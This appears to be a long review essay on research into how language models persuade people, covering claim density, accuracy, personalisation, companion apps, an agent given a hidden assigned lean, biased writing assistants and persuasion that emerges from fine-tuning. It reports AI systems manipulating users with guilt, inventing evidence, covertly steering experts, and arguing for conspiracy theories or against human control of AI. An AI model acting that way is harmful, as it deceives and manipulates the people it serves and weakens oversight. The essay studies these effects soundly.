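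Some strategies are also poorly suited to a machine. For storytelling, the model was instructed to use authentic personal experience and describe someone it had recently spoken to online, whom it had to invent. For social proof, it was instructed to establish that it belonged to the participant's community. A human canvasser can do both honestly. People may also find AI less empathic. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to these strategies as language models carried them out.

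To find out why the information instruction worked, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims per conversation accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions, and 75 per cent among models that companies had trained themselves. No other feature the researchers examined predicted persuasion as well.

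That does not show that each claim causes 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but an instruction to use information changes more than the number of claims, and may also make replies longer, better organised or more relevant to the participant's doubts. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, but with so few instructions it could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

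The reward model made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15 per cent of the gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from choosing claims that answered the participant's objection.

Each additional claim probably also adds less as the number of claims grows. The average conversation in the 2025 study had 5.6 claims and an effect of 9.4 points. In the 2026 contest against debaters and canvassers, AI made about 37 claims per conversation. If each additional claim had added 0.3 points, the effect would have been close to 19 points, but it was about 13. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different issues and participants.

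Still, other experiments suggest that content matters. Conversations about conspiracy theories lost most of their effect when Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The AI in the 2026 contest lost its lead when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, which cut the number of claims it made by two thirds. Evidence seems to be a large part of how AI changes opinions, though nobody has isolated the effect of adding a single fact.

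### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The hopeful view holds only if the evidence is true as well as effective. Hackenburg and colleagues used one model to extract 466,769 claims and another to search the web and rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 per cent did. In a check on 198 messages, the ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), though all those messages came from one version of GPT-4o.

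Accuracy fell in several of the conditions that made models more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. Telling it to use information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Adding the reward model to open models lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points. Training them to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate but no more persuasive.

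Someone talking to GPT-4o about a policy could therefore hear more true claims and more false ones. If it made 25 claims at 62 per cent accuracy, she would hear about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with about eight and two if it made 10 claims at 78 per cent accuracy. Whether she is better informed depends on which claims she remembers and how much they matter.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model pressed for more facts may run short of accurate ones. If so, a developer could make a persuasive model more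 accurate without losing much of its effect. The fabrication test is weak evidence for this, however, because the instruction changed the model's accuracy only slightly.

Finally, the researchers estimated the persuasive effect of combining the most effective model, training, instruction and personal data. They used part of their data to predict which combinations would work best, then measured the effect in the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. The effect averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims each, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

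### Conviction, understanding and a reluctance to argue

Other researchers think that an AI persuader's manner, or what people believe about it, matters. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues studied people taking a quiz for money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at steering them towards an answer, right or wrong, than human persuaders who could earn a bonus for succeeding. An analysis of the messages suggested that this was because the model expressed more conviction. For example, it might write that the capital of Australia is certainly Canberra, where a person would write that it probably is.

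Conviction and claim density are hard to separate. A sentence with an exact figure usually sounds confident, so a model that makes more claims will tend to sound more confident. Confidence may matter especially in a quiz, where a player who does not know the answer has little else to judge by. An experimenter could separate conviction from claim density by giving everyone the same facts but adding "perhaps" and "I think" to half the messages.

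Dönmez and Falenska (2025) examined how language models show that they understand the other side. They gave three older models political posts from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView and told each model that it had one chance to change the writer's view. They then used classifiers to detect nine social signals in the replies, including knowledge, similarity, support and trust. Nearly every AI reply expressed trust in the other person, often by opening with "I understand your perspective", the phrase in the paper's title. Among human comments that had changed someone's mind, trust was the second rarest signal. Knowledge and similarity were more common in those comments than in human comments generally.

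In Dönmez and Falenska's study, crowdworkers compared AI replies with successful human comments, and in 83 per cent of cases thought the AI reply was more likely to change the mind of the person being answered. The crowdworkers were guessing about someone else, and the study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The AI replies also differed from the human ones in much more than politeness.

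Expressing understanding may still help models persuade, even though deep listening did poorly in the 2025 study. If models say they understand without being told to, the basic instruction probably produced such phrases too, so the study compared ordinary politeness with a great deal of listening. Measuring how much the politeness contributes would require testing a deliberately blunt chatbot that offers the same facts without the sympathy.

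*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

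Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed in advance, or that it could not really hold an opinion. Arguing with it would then be pointless. This fits earlier evidence that people tried harder to appease an interviewer they thought was human. In both cases, they cared more about what a person thought of them.

The design has an advantage over most comparisons of AI and human persuaders because the same model wrote every reply, so the difference must come from who people believed wrote them. But few people care deeply about when to exercise, and the result may not apply to topics like immigration, which they may argue about with anyone. The belief also can't explain why information worked better than moral appeals in the 2025 study, where participants had no more reason to suspect an AI under one instruction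 than under another. Debunking conversations work even when people think the AI is a human. Reluctance to argue with an AI may increase the effect of everything it says, but the choice of strategy determines how large that effect is before the increase.

Beliefs about an AI can also make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a short message warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their side made its corrections of economic misconceptions less persuasive. People evidently judge facts partly by who offers them.

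### From agreeing to signing

All these explanations concern opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether they also apply to actions, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. The control group talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling. Participants counted as signing only if they then opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation.

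In the first experiment, run in September 2025, the conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from their bonus. They did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that earned money for the organisation, although that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. In the second experiment, run in March 2026, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points.

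The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions, as in the 2025 study, but it was the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Planning added 21.2 points and commitment 20.6. The most successful strategy for getting signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the others as it went along. Across the strategies, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with changes in opinion (0.85) but not with changes in signing (−0.16).

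Opinions moved mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. This helps explain the results for information, since someone who has wanted voting reform for years doesn't need more facts about it but may never have been shown the petition. Political scientists call getting existing supporters to act mobilisation rather than persuasion, but it counts as persuasion under the definition used here because it changes what people do.

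The researchers found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they tested too few conditions to rule one out. The correlation across eight strategies was 0.18, with a plausible range of about −0.6 to 0.8. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, it was 0.05, with a range of roughly −0.5 to 0.55. The study is better evidence that strategies can rank differently on opinions than on signing. A campaign that chose its chatbot's instructions by measuring opinions might have picked the ones that collected the fewest signatures.

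It is also unclear how much the strategies contributed. All eight chatbots had instructions to get a signature, while the control group's chatbot never mentioned the petition. Being asked to sign and spending seven minutes on the subject could account for most of the effect the strategies had in common. A chatbot that described the petition neutrally and then asked for a signature would have shown how much the strategies added. The researchers suspect that getting people to engage matters more than choosing the right rhetoric, and they note that signing takes little effort.

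If engagement matters most, improving a petition's wording should achieve little. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a real platform that gave people an AI tool for writing their petitions. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures, or received a comment within 30 days, stayed the same or fell. The tool could not bring petitions readers or answer readers who were undecided.

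## Whether knowing the person makes AI more persuasive

In the 2025 study of 76,977 British adults, personal data added only about 0.4 points to the model's effect, although many warnings about AI persuasion assume that such information makes a system far more powerful. That finding is mostly about facts the model had from the start. A charity's chatbot might have a woman's age and politics on file before she types a word. She might also tell it during the conversation that she stopped giving because of the chief executive's salary, or she might have talked to it every evening for a year. People often call all of this "personalisation", but studies of fitting a message to her traits provide little evidence about the effect of answering her objections or building a relationship with her.

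### Persuasion profiles

Designers of persuasive technology tailored messages to individuals before language models could write them. A persuasion profile is a record of how well different strategies work on one person. Kaptein and Eckles had found that appeals to authority worked on average but could backfire with up to 35 per cent of people. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, built a system that could identify those people and try a different strategy.

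They explain the method with a building that wants visitors to use its revolving door, which keeps the heat in, instead of the sliding door beside it. A camera recognises each visitor, a screen shows one of several messages, and the system records which door the visitor takes. A few visits are not much to go on, so the system combines the visitor's own record with everyone else's:

estimated chance of success = (*k* + *M* × *μ*) ÷ (*n* + *M*)

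Here *n* is how often this visitor has seen the message, *k* is how often it worked, *μ* is its success rate with other visitors, and *M* is the weight the system gives to that rate. Suppose an expert's advice works on 70 per cent of other visitors but has worked only 3 times out of 10 on a particular man. If *M* is 10, the estimate for him is (3 + 7) ÷ 20 = 50 per cent. If it has worked 12 times out of 40, the estimate falls to (12 + 7) ÷ 50 = 38 per cent. To choose a message, the system draws a random value from the plausible range of success rates for each one and shows the message with the highest draw. This gives messages with little data a chance to be shown, whereas always showing the message with the highest estimate might prevent the system from ever finding a better one.

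Kaptein and van Halteren tested a system that chose email reminders according to each user's profile. The test included 1,129 users of a commercial activity monitor, who had to connect it to a computer to upload their data and got a reminder if they had not done so for three days. One group always got a plain reminder, and a second always got one that cited experts, the appeal that had scored best in a pretest. A third group got randomly chosen messages, and the system chose the messages for the fourth.

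Reminders worked less well the more of them people received, but this decline was slower with the adaptive system than with the plain reminder or the experts. The adaptive system's advantage over random choice could have been due to chance, so some of the benefit may have come from variety. The plain reminder had the highest overall success rate, at 28.5 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the adaptive system. Users received only about nine reminders each on average, which gave the system little to learn from.

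Other early tests were more encouraging. Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues explain in *Personalizing persuasive technologies* that designers can build a profile from a questionnaire as well as from behaviour. In *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012), 73 people received text messages for two weeks to help them snack less. Messages that matched their questionnaire scores reduced snacking more than random or mismatched ones. Kaptein reports in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* that an online shop earned more with persuasion profiles than without them.

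A profile describes how to persuade someone, whatever the purpose. If a fitness app records that a woman responds to experts, a lender with access to her profile could use an expert to sell her a loan.

### Advertisements written for a personality

Kaptein's systems chose among messages that people had written in advance, whereas a language model can write a new one for each receiver. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested model-written messages with 1,788 people in seven small studies. In one, they asked a model for an iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. Participants compared the two and took a personality test, and extraverts tended to prefer the one written for an extravert. Across all seven studies, 30 of 33 tests went in the expected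 direction and 20 were statistically significant.

Most of these tests compared a matching message with one written for a different kind of person. An extravert may prefer the lively advertisement only because the other was written for someone unlike her. She might have liked an ordinary advertisement just as much.

The last study dealt with this problem. The researchers already knew the personalities of its 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement to suit their most pronounced trait. Participants said how much they would pay, but did not have to buy anything. Those who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. For Nike trainers, the difference was $5 and could have been due to chance.

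In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tried the same approach with political advertisements and found that those matching the reader's personality were slightly more persuasive.

### What the 81.7 per cent measures

The most quoted figure on personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

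*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi and colleagues, 2024), a working paper based on the first 820 people, reported that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent by 81.7 per cent, compared with human debaters who had no such data. The final article gives 81.2 per cent. These figures are increases in odds, which are not the same as percentage increases in the number of people persuaded.

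Suppose that 30 in 100 people who debate a human end up on their opponent's side of the scale. The odds are 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.7 per cent gives 0.43 × 1.817 = 0.78. To turn odds back into a share, divide them by one plus themselves:

0.78 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 0.44

So 44 in 100 would end up siding with GPT-4, an increase of 14 percentage points. The same change in odds would raise a share of 10 in 100 to 17, and a share of 80 in 100 to 88.

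The 2025 article also reports that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time. This is the same result in another form (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644), and it excludes ties, which may be common on a five-point scale.

According to the working paper, people who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved 0.14 points towards it on the scale itself, while people who debated a human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent. More than half of the 0.36-point gap therefore came from people who hardened their views against a human. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, since they presented their own arguments before reading their opponent's.

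The 81.7 per cent also doesn't isolate the effect of personal data, because it compares an AI that had the data with humans who did not. Isolating that effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues called that difference statistically significant in the 2025 article, but they report in their *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error. Personal data raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. They now advise caution about crediting GPT-4's success to personalisation alone. The experiment was too small to tell whether the six facts helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all. Human debaters gained nothing detectable from the same facts, although they had only a few minutes to use them.

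### Larger studies that found little

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a much larger experiment with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues, including sanctions on China and support for NATO. It tailored some messages to between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, and others to false information about the reader. It did not tailor the rest.

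The untailored messages moved opinions by 6.2 points compared with a control group, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped. Giving GPT-4 more facts also did not make its messages detectably more persuasive.

On NATO, the untailored message moved opinions by 8.4 points, compared with 5.6 for correctly tailored messages and 1.0 for wrongly tailored ones. A study that compared only the two kinds of tailored message would have made personalisation look very effective. Most of the tests by Matz and colleagues may have the same problem.

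Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best arguments for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also misjudge what different groups believe, or write as if everyone in a group held the group's most typical view. It might then focus on student debt in a message to a young Democrat who has none and cares mainly about defence.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the person. It reports two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing position. Generic and tailored messages both changed attitudes, and most effects in the study were between 2.5 and 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about two points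 or more between strategies, so they would probably have missed a benefit as small as the 0.4 points found in the 2025 British study.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model knew | What researchers compared tailoring with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Usually one personality trait or moral value | Mostly messages for other kinds of people; generic advertisements in the last study | Ratings of the message, stated willingness to pay | 20 of 33 tests significant |
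| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Human debaters; GPT-4 without the facts | Agreement after a debate | Clear advantage over humans, uncertain advantage over GPT-4 without the facts |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | Untailored and wrongly tailored messages | Support for a policy | No detectable advantage over untailored messages |
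| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political facts | Generic messages | Change in attitude | No detectable advantage |

Teeny and Matz think demographic facts are too crude for tailoring messages and that psychological traits would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts answer in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that facts such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain them. They agree that GPT-4 may not have tailored its messages strongly enough. The kind of data may matter, but none of these studies compared demographic facts with personality scores using the same model, issue and outcome.

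The studies disagree at least partly because they measured different outcomes. It is easier to get people to like an advertisement than to change their minds about NATO. In the study by Matz and colleagues in which each person saw only one version of a message, matching the message to the person raised ratings of its effectiveness but had no detectable effect on how much people would pay or donate.

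The effect of personalisation may also depend on the subject. A weekend in Rome can truthfully be promoted to an extravert for its nightlife and to someone curious about history for its ruins. The case for sanctions on China is harder to vary without dropping the best arguments. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports that research commonly finds individualised messages more successful than generic ones. This fits some results on advertising, but not the two largest political studies here.

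Richer data might still help. Kellogg Insight points out that people confide in chatbots, so their chat histories could reveal far more than a voter file does. But the model would also have to use the information well. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it tended to write one sentence for each trait instead of combining them into an advertisement suited to the whole person.

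### Adapting within a conversation

Traits are a rough guide to someone's reasons. Two women of the same age, party and education may both oppose a new railway, one because of its cost and the other because it would run through a wood near her house. A model can learn each woman's reason by talking to her.

It is uncertain whether conversing with a person makes AI more persuasive. In a study by Argyle and colleagues, a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly for its side did no better than a single generic message. They also tried motivational interviewing, in which the model asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. This was often the least effective strategy, much like deep listening in the 2025 British study. But in that study, ordinary persuasive conversations did better than written messages. Argyle and colleagues kept their conversations short and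 suggest that longer ones might give different results.

*Tailored Truths* (2025) also has mixed results. The model's personalised debates were less persuasive than fixed written arguments, but those that also used statistics were more persuasive. Personal information may be most useful when it helps the model choose among strong arguments, though the model could invent the statistics in this study.

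When conversations do better, it could be because they contain more facts, not because the facts answer the person's objections. In the debunking experiments, one message that answered the believer's own reasons had most of a conversation's effect, which comes closer to separating these explanations. Researchers could separate them fully by showing some participants replies that the model had written to another person's objections. These replies would be just as long and factual but, like the wrongly tailored messages about NATO, would not fit the person reading them.

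### Building a relationship

A user may come to trust or depend on an AI system over weeks or months, and Barnes expected companions to gain influence this way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of such relationships run by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the open model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday.

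The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it wrote, to vary how strongly its replies encouraged closeness with the user. Adding the whole vector (+1) made the model warm and personal, so that it expressed emotions and interest in the user, while subtracting it (−1) made the model cold and formal. They tested five versions across this range. The typical model released in 2025 would have been at about +0.28, so most people already use slightly warm AI. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and gave some of the models access to earlier conversations.

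In the first session, participants rated the versions that sought closeness 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the versions that avoided it. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. But people became more attached to the warm versions even as they enjoyed them less. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on average with the versions that sought closeness, and it grew over the month, especially in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. A month of conversations brought no detectable benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

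The trial measured attachment rather than persuasion. Its closest measure to persuasion was reliance, which included acting on the model's advice. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the versions that sought closeness, and 8.6 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed policy. But someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a family quarrel won't necessarily adopt its views on immigration.

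The trial suggests that an AI companion could collect data that would be very useful to a persuader. Participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, well above the other measures of attachment, and was slightly higher with the warmer versions. But the model's access to earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model.

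Some commercial AI companions already use emotional appeals to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. On average, 37.4 per cent of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as guilt, fear of missing out or an attempt to stop the user from leaving. The most common tactics implied that the user was leaving too soon or neglecting the companion's feelings. A companion might answer "goodnight" by asking why the user is going already when it has waited for them all day.

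The apps sent these replies after only four messages, so they made emotional demands before a relationship had time to develop. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness, never used such tactics, so a companion app does not need them. The 37.4 per cent measures how often the apps used these tactics, not how many people stayed. Even if a user does stay for another ten minutes, that is not evidence that the companion could change her vote.

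None of these studies combined long acquaintance, a persuasive aim and detailed personal data. The four-week trial involved long acquaintance but no persuasive aim. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues had both, but the assistant's attempts at persuasion were limited to a sentence or two at a time. In the debates, GPT-4 was used to persuade, but it had at most six facts about each person and talked with them for only ten minutes.

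An AI companion that someone trusts and talks to often could remember which arguments had persuaded them before and use those again. If much the same arguments work best on everyone, its memory might add little, but trust and repetition could still matter. To find out, researchers could randomly vary how long people had known an assistant and how much it remembered about them, then have it argue openly for a policy. They would need to limit the trial to topics on which a change of mind would do little harm, because they would be asking participants to grow attached to a system built to persuade them.

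## Whether an AI system can persuade without being told to

In most experiments on AI persuasion, someone instructs the model to change people's minds, so its messages are clearly designed to do so, as the definition requires. Few people give such instructions in ordinary use, but an assistant may still influence them. It may favour one option when a user asks for advice, or suggest sentences that contain an opinion while she writes. Its training may have made it prone to argue, or it may agree with her so readily that she becomes surer of what she already thought.

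### An agent with a lean

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent, a system that carries out whole tasks, keep the important decisions for themselves. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a randomised trial for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Each participant spent about an hour analysing data from an invented farming cooperative with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members, and participants had to estimate how much the service helped and recommend whether to expand or end it.

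The work involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels, adjusting for differences between farms |
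| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option. For example, if the advice led farmers to buy more fertiliser and grow more wheat, yield per hectare would rise, but yield relative to cost might not.

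A coin flip set which option the agent would favour for each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of participants who had already taken a side switched after the agent disagreed with them.

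The lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier analytical decisions had already done much to determine the recommendation, because the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, and a different measure or weighting could move the estimate above or below that threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations from the coin flips for the earlier decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

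Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Wright reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but nobody suspected that a coin toss had determined what the agent favoured.

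The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. That is a minor weakness, since flexible analysis is unlikely to produce a gap of 72 points. It matters more that the participants knew statistics but not farming, because an agronomist might have had firmer views on how to measure a harvest. Nearly a third of the participants also had at most two years' experience of analysis, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

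The trial shows the effect of an assigned lean. It does not show that ordinary agents argue for one side, because the experimenters chose the lean and told the agent to defend it. KIberblick reports that an agent given no lean chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Such an agent has consistent defaults, though it might argue for them less strongly. If thousands of analysts accepted the same defaults, their reports would agree whether or not the evidence required it.

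The trial's setting also suited this kind of influence. The chatbot gave its view on decisions that users had to make within the hour, whereas in the eight-week stealth experiment it had to find chances to bring up a subject that users rarely raised.

### Persuasion, deference or convenience

Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether participants "were persuaded or went along". A person is persuaded if she finds the agent's reasons convincing. She may instead defer to its choice because she trusts it, or go along with it because thinking of an alternative would take effort.

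The repeated arguments may be weaker evidence of persuasion than they look, because people who have to justify a choice often use whatever reasons they have recently heard, even if those reasons did not affect their decision. The fact that some people switched sides also looks like evidence of persuasion.

It would have been fairly sensible for participants to defer to the agent. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with AI. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. If the two groups of analysts were otherwise similar, participants had good reason to trust the agent's technical work. That didn't give them reason to trust its choice between the two measures, which was decided by a coin toss, but accepting the choice was not an error because both measures were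 defensible.

There are also signs that people rely on agents for convenience. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one in 77 per cent of decisions, and that in 39 per cent the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a similar trade-off among 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science assessment. Participants who delegated more work finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to leave parts unfinished so that they could check the agent's work.

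People can also absorb a suggestion that comes with no argument. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the prices on property listings shown to estate agents and students. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the altered prices influenced them as strongly as the students. Most of the agents denied this and credited their professional judgement. The analysts who didn't mention Claude may also have been unaware of its influence, and its suggestion alone may have been enough to sway them.

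Researchers could test this by having the agent argue for an option with some participants and use the same option without arguing for it with others. If both groups accepted the option equally often, the arguments would not explain the result. Researchers could also give everyone new data a week later, with no agent. Someone persuaded that yield per hectare was the better measure should choose it again, while someone who had only wanted to finish would have no particular reason to.

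### Writing assistants with opinions

When a fundraiser asks a model to augment her hospice letter, the intended receiver is the donor. But she reads the model's suggestions first, and they may change her views too. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, call this "latent persuasion". A model that produces some opinions more often than others makes those opinions easier to express, and it may do so by accident.

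Researchers asked 1,506 people to reply to a Reddit-style discussion about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. Everyone else had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, set up to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad. When participants paused for three quarters of a second, the assistant began to suggest a continuation in grey text. They could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another suggestion or keep typing.

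The researchers first tried to give GPT-3 an opinion by putting a hidden instruction before the participant's text, but if she argued strongly for the other side, the model continued her argument. They then added a second instruction just before her latest sentence, which kept the suggestions on the chosen side even when she disagreed.

The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a later survey. The survey is better evidence that their opinions had changed, since a post might favour social media only because it contained the assistant's words. To reduce the pressure to give the expected answer, the researchers did not ask their main survey question immediately after the writing task.

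In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues report two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total. Participants again shifted their attitudes towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice its bias. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly 0.5 points on a five-point scale. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved views on basic income by about the same amount, although the issues and participants were different.

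Participants' views shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. This counts against the idea that they changed their minds only because they had written down an opinion and wanted to be consistent with it. Reading the suggestions may have been enough, by showing people arguments or making one side seem more common. But participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so comparing those who did with those who didn't cannot show how much the writing itself contributed.

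Like Anthropic's agent, these assistants got their opinions from experimenters. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strong slant to see what was possible, so their results do not show how much ordinary writing tools change people's views. A commercial assistant might have a much weaker slant but affect far more writing, which other people would then read.

### A habit of arguing learned in training

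A model might also start arguing for a position when neither its makers nor its users want it to. Chang, Ho and colleagues tested for this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in *Emergent Persuasion* (2025). They took 600 claims, ranging from harmless facts to plainly harmful proposals, and simulated a user who doubted each one. They did not instruct Qwen to persuade the user, and another language model judged whether its first reply tried to do so. The study measured only attempts at persuasion, so it doesn't show whether they would work on people.

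The researchers first steered the model by adding patterns to its internal activity, as in the month-long trial of human-AI relationships. They used patterns for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and one taken from examples of persuasion. None reliably made the model try to persuade more often. In one test, the hallucination pattern raised the rate of attempts to promote conspiracy theories from 24 to 28 per cent, but attempts on most other subjects fell slightly.

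Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it on further examples, had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on replies written in an evil persona. They fine-tuned another on 1,014 benign persuasive arguments about ordinary topics, after removing 280 deliberately deceptive ones from the original set.

| Type of claim | Original model | Fine-tuned on evil replies | Fine-tuned on benign persuasion |
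|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful proposals | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The figures measure how often the model tried to persuade the user of the claim. Four per cent is small, but the original model never did so. When a user said that kidnapping and torture were wrong, for example, the original model agreed. The model trained on benign arguments replied that "there may be situations where such extreme measures are necessary".

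A company that trained a chatbot on honest sales conversations might therefore get one that also argues for conspiracy theories. But the experiment does not show that the persuasive content of the examples caused the change. Every example paired a claim with an argument for it, so the model may have learned to answer claims with arguments. The training may also have weakened the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning a third copy on harmless text that did not argue for anything would help separate these explanations. The study also used only one small model and one set of persuasive examples, and no human checked the AI judge's decisions.

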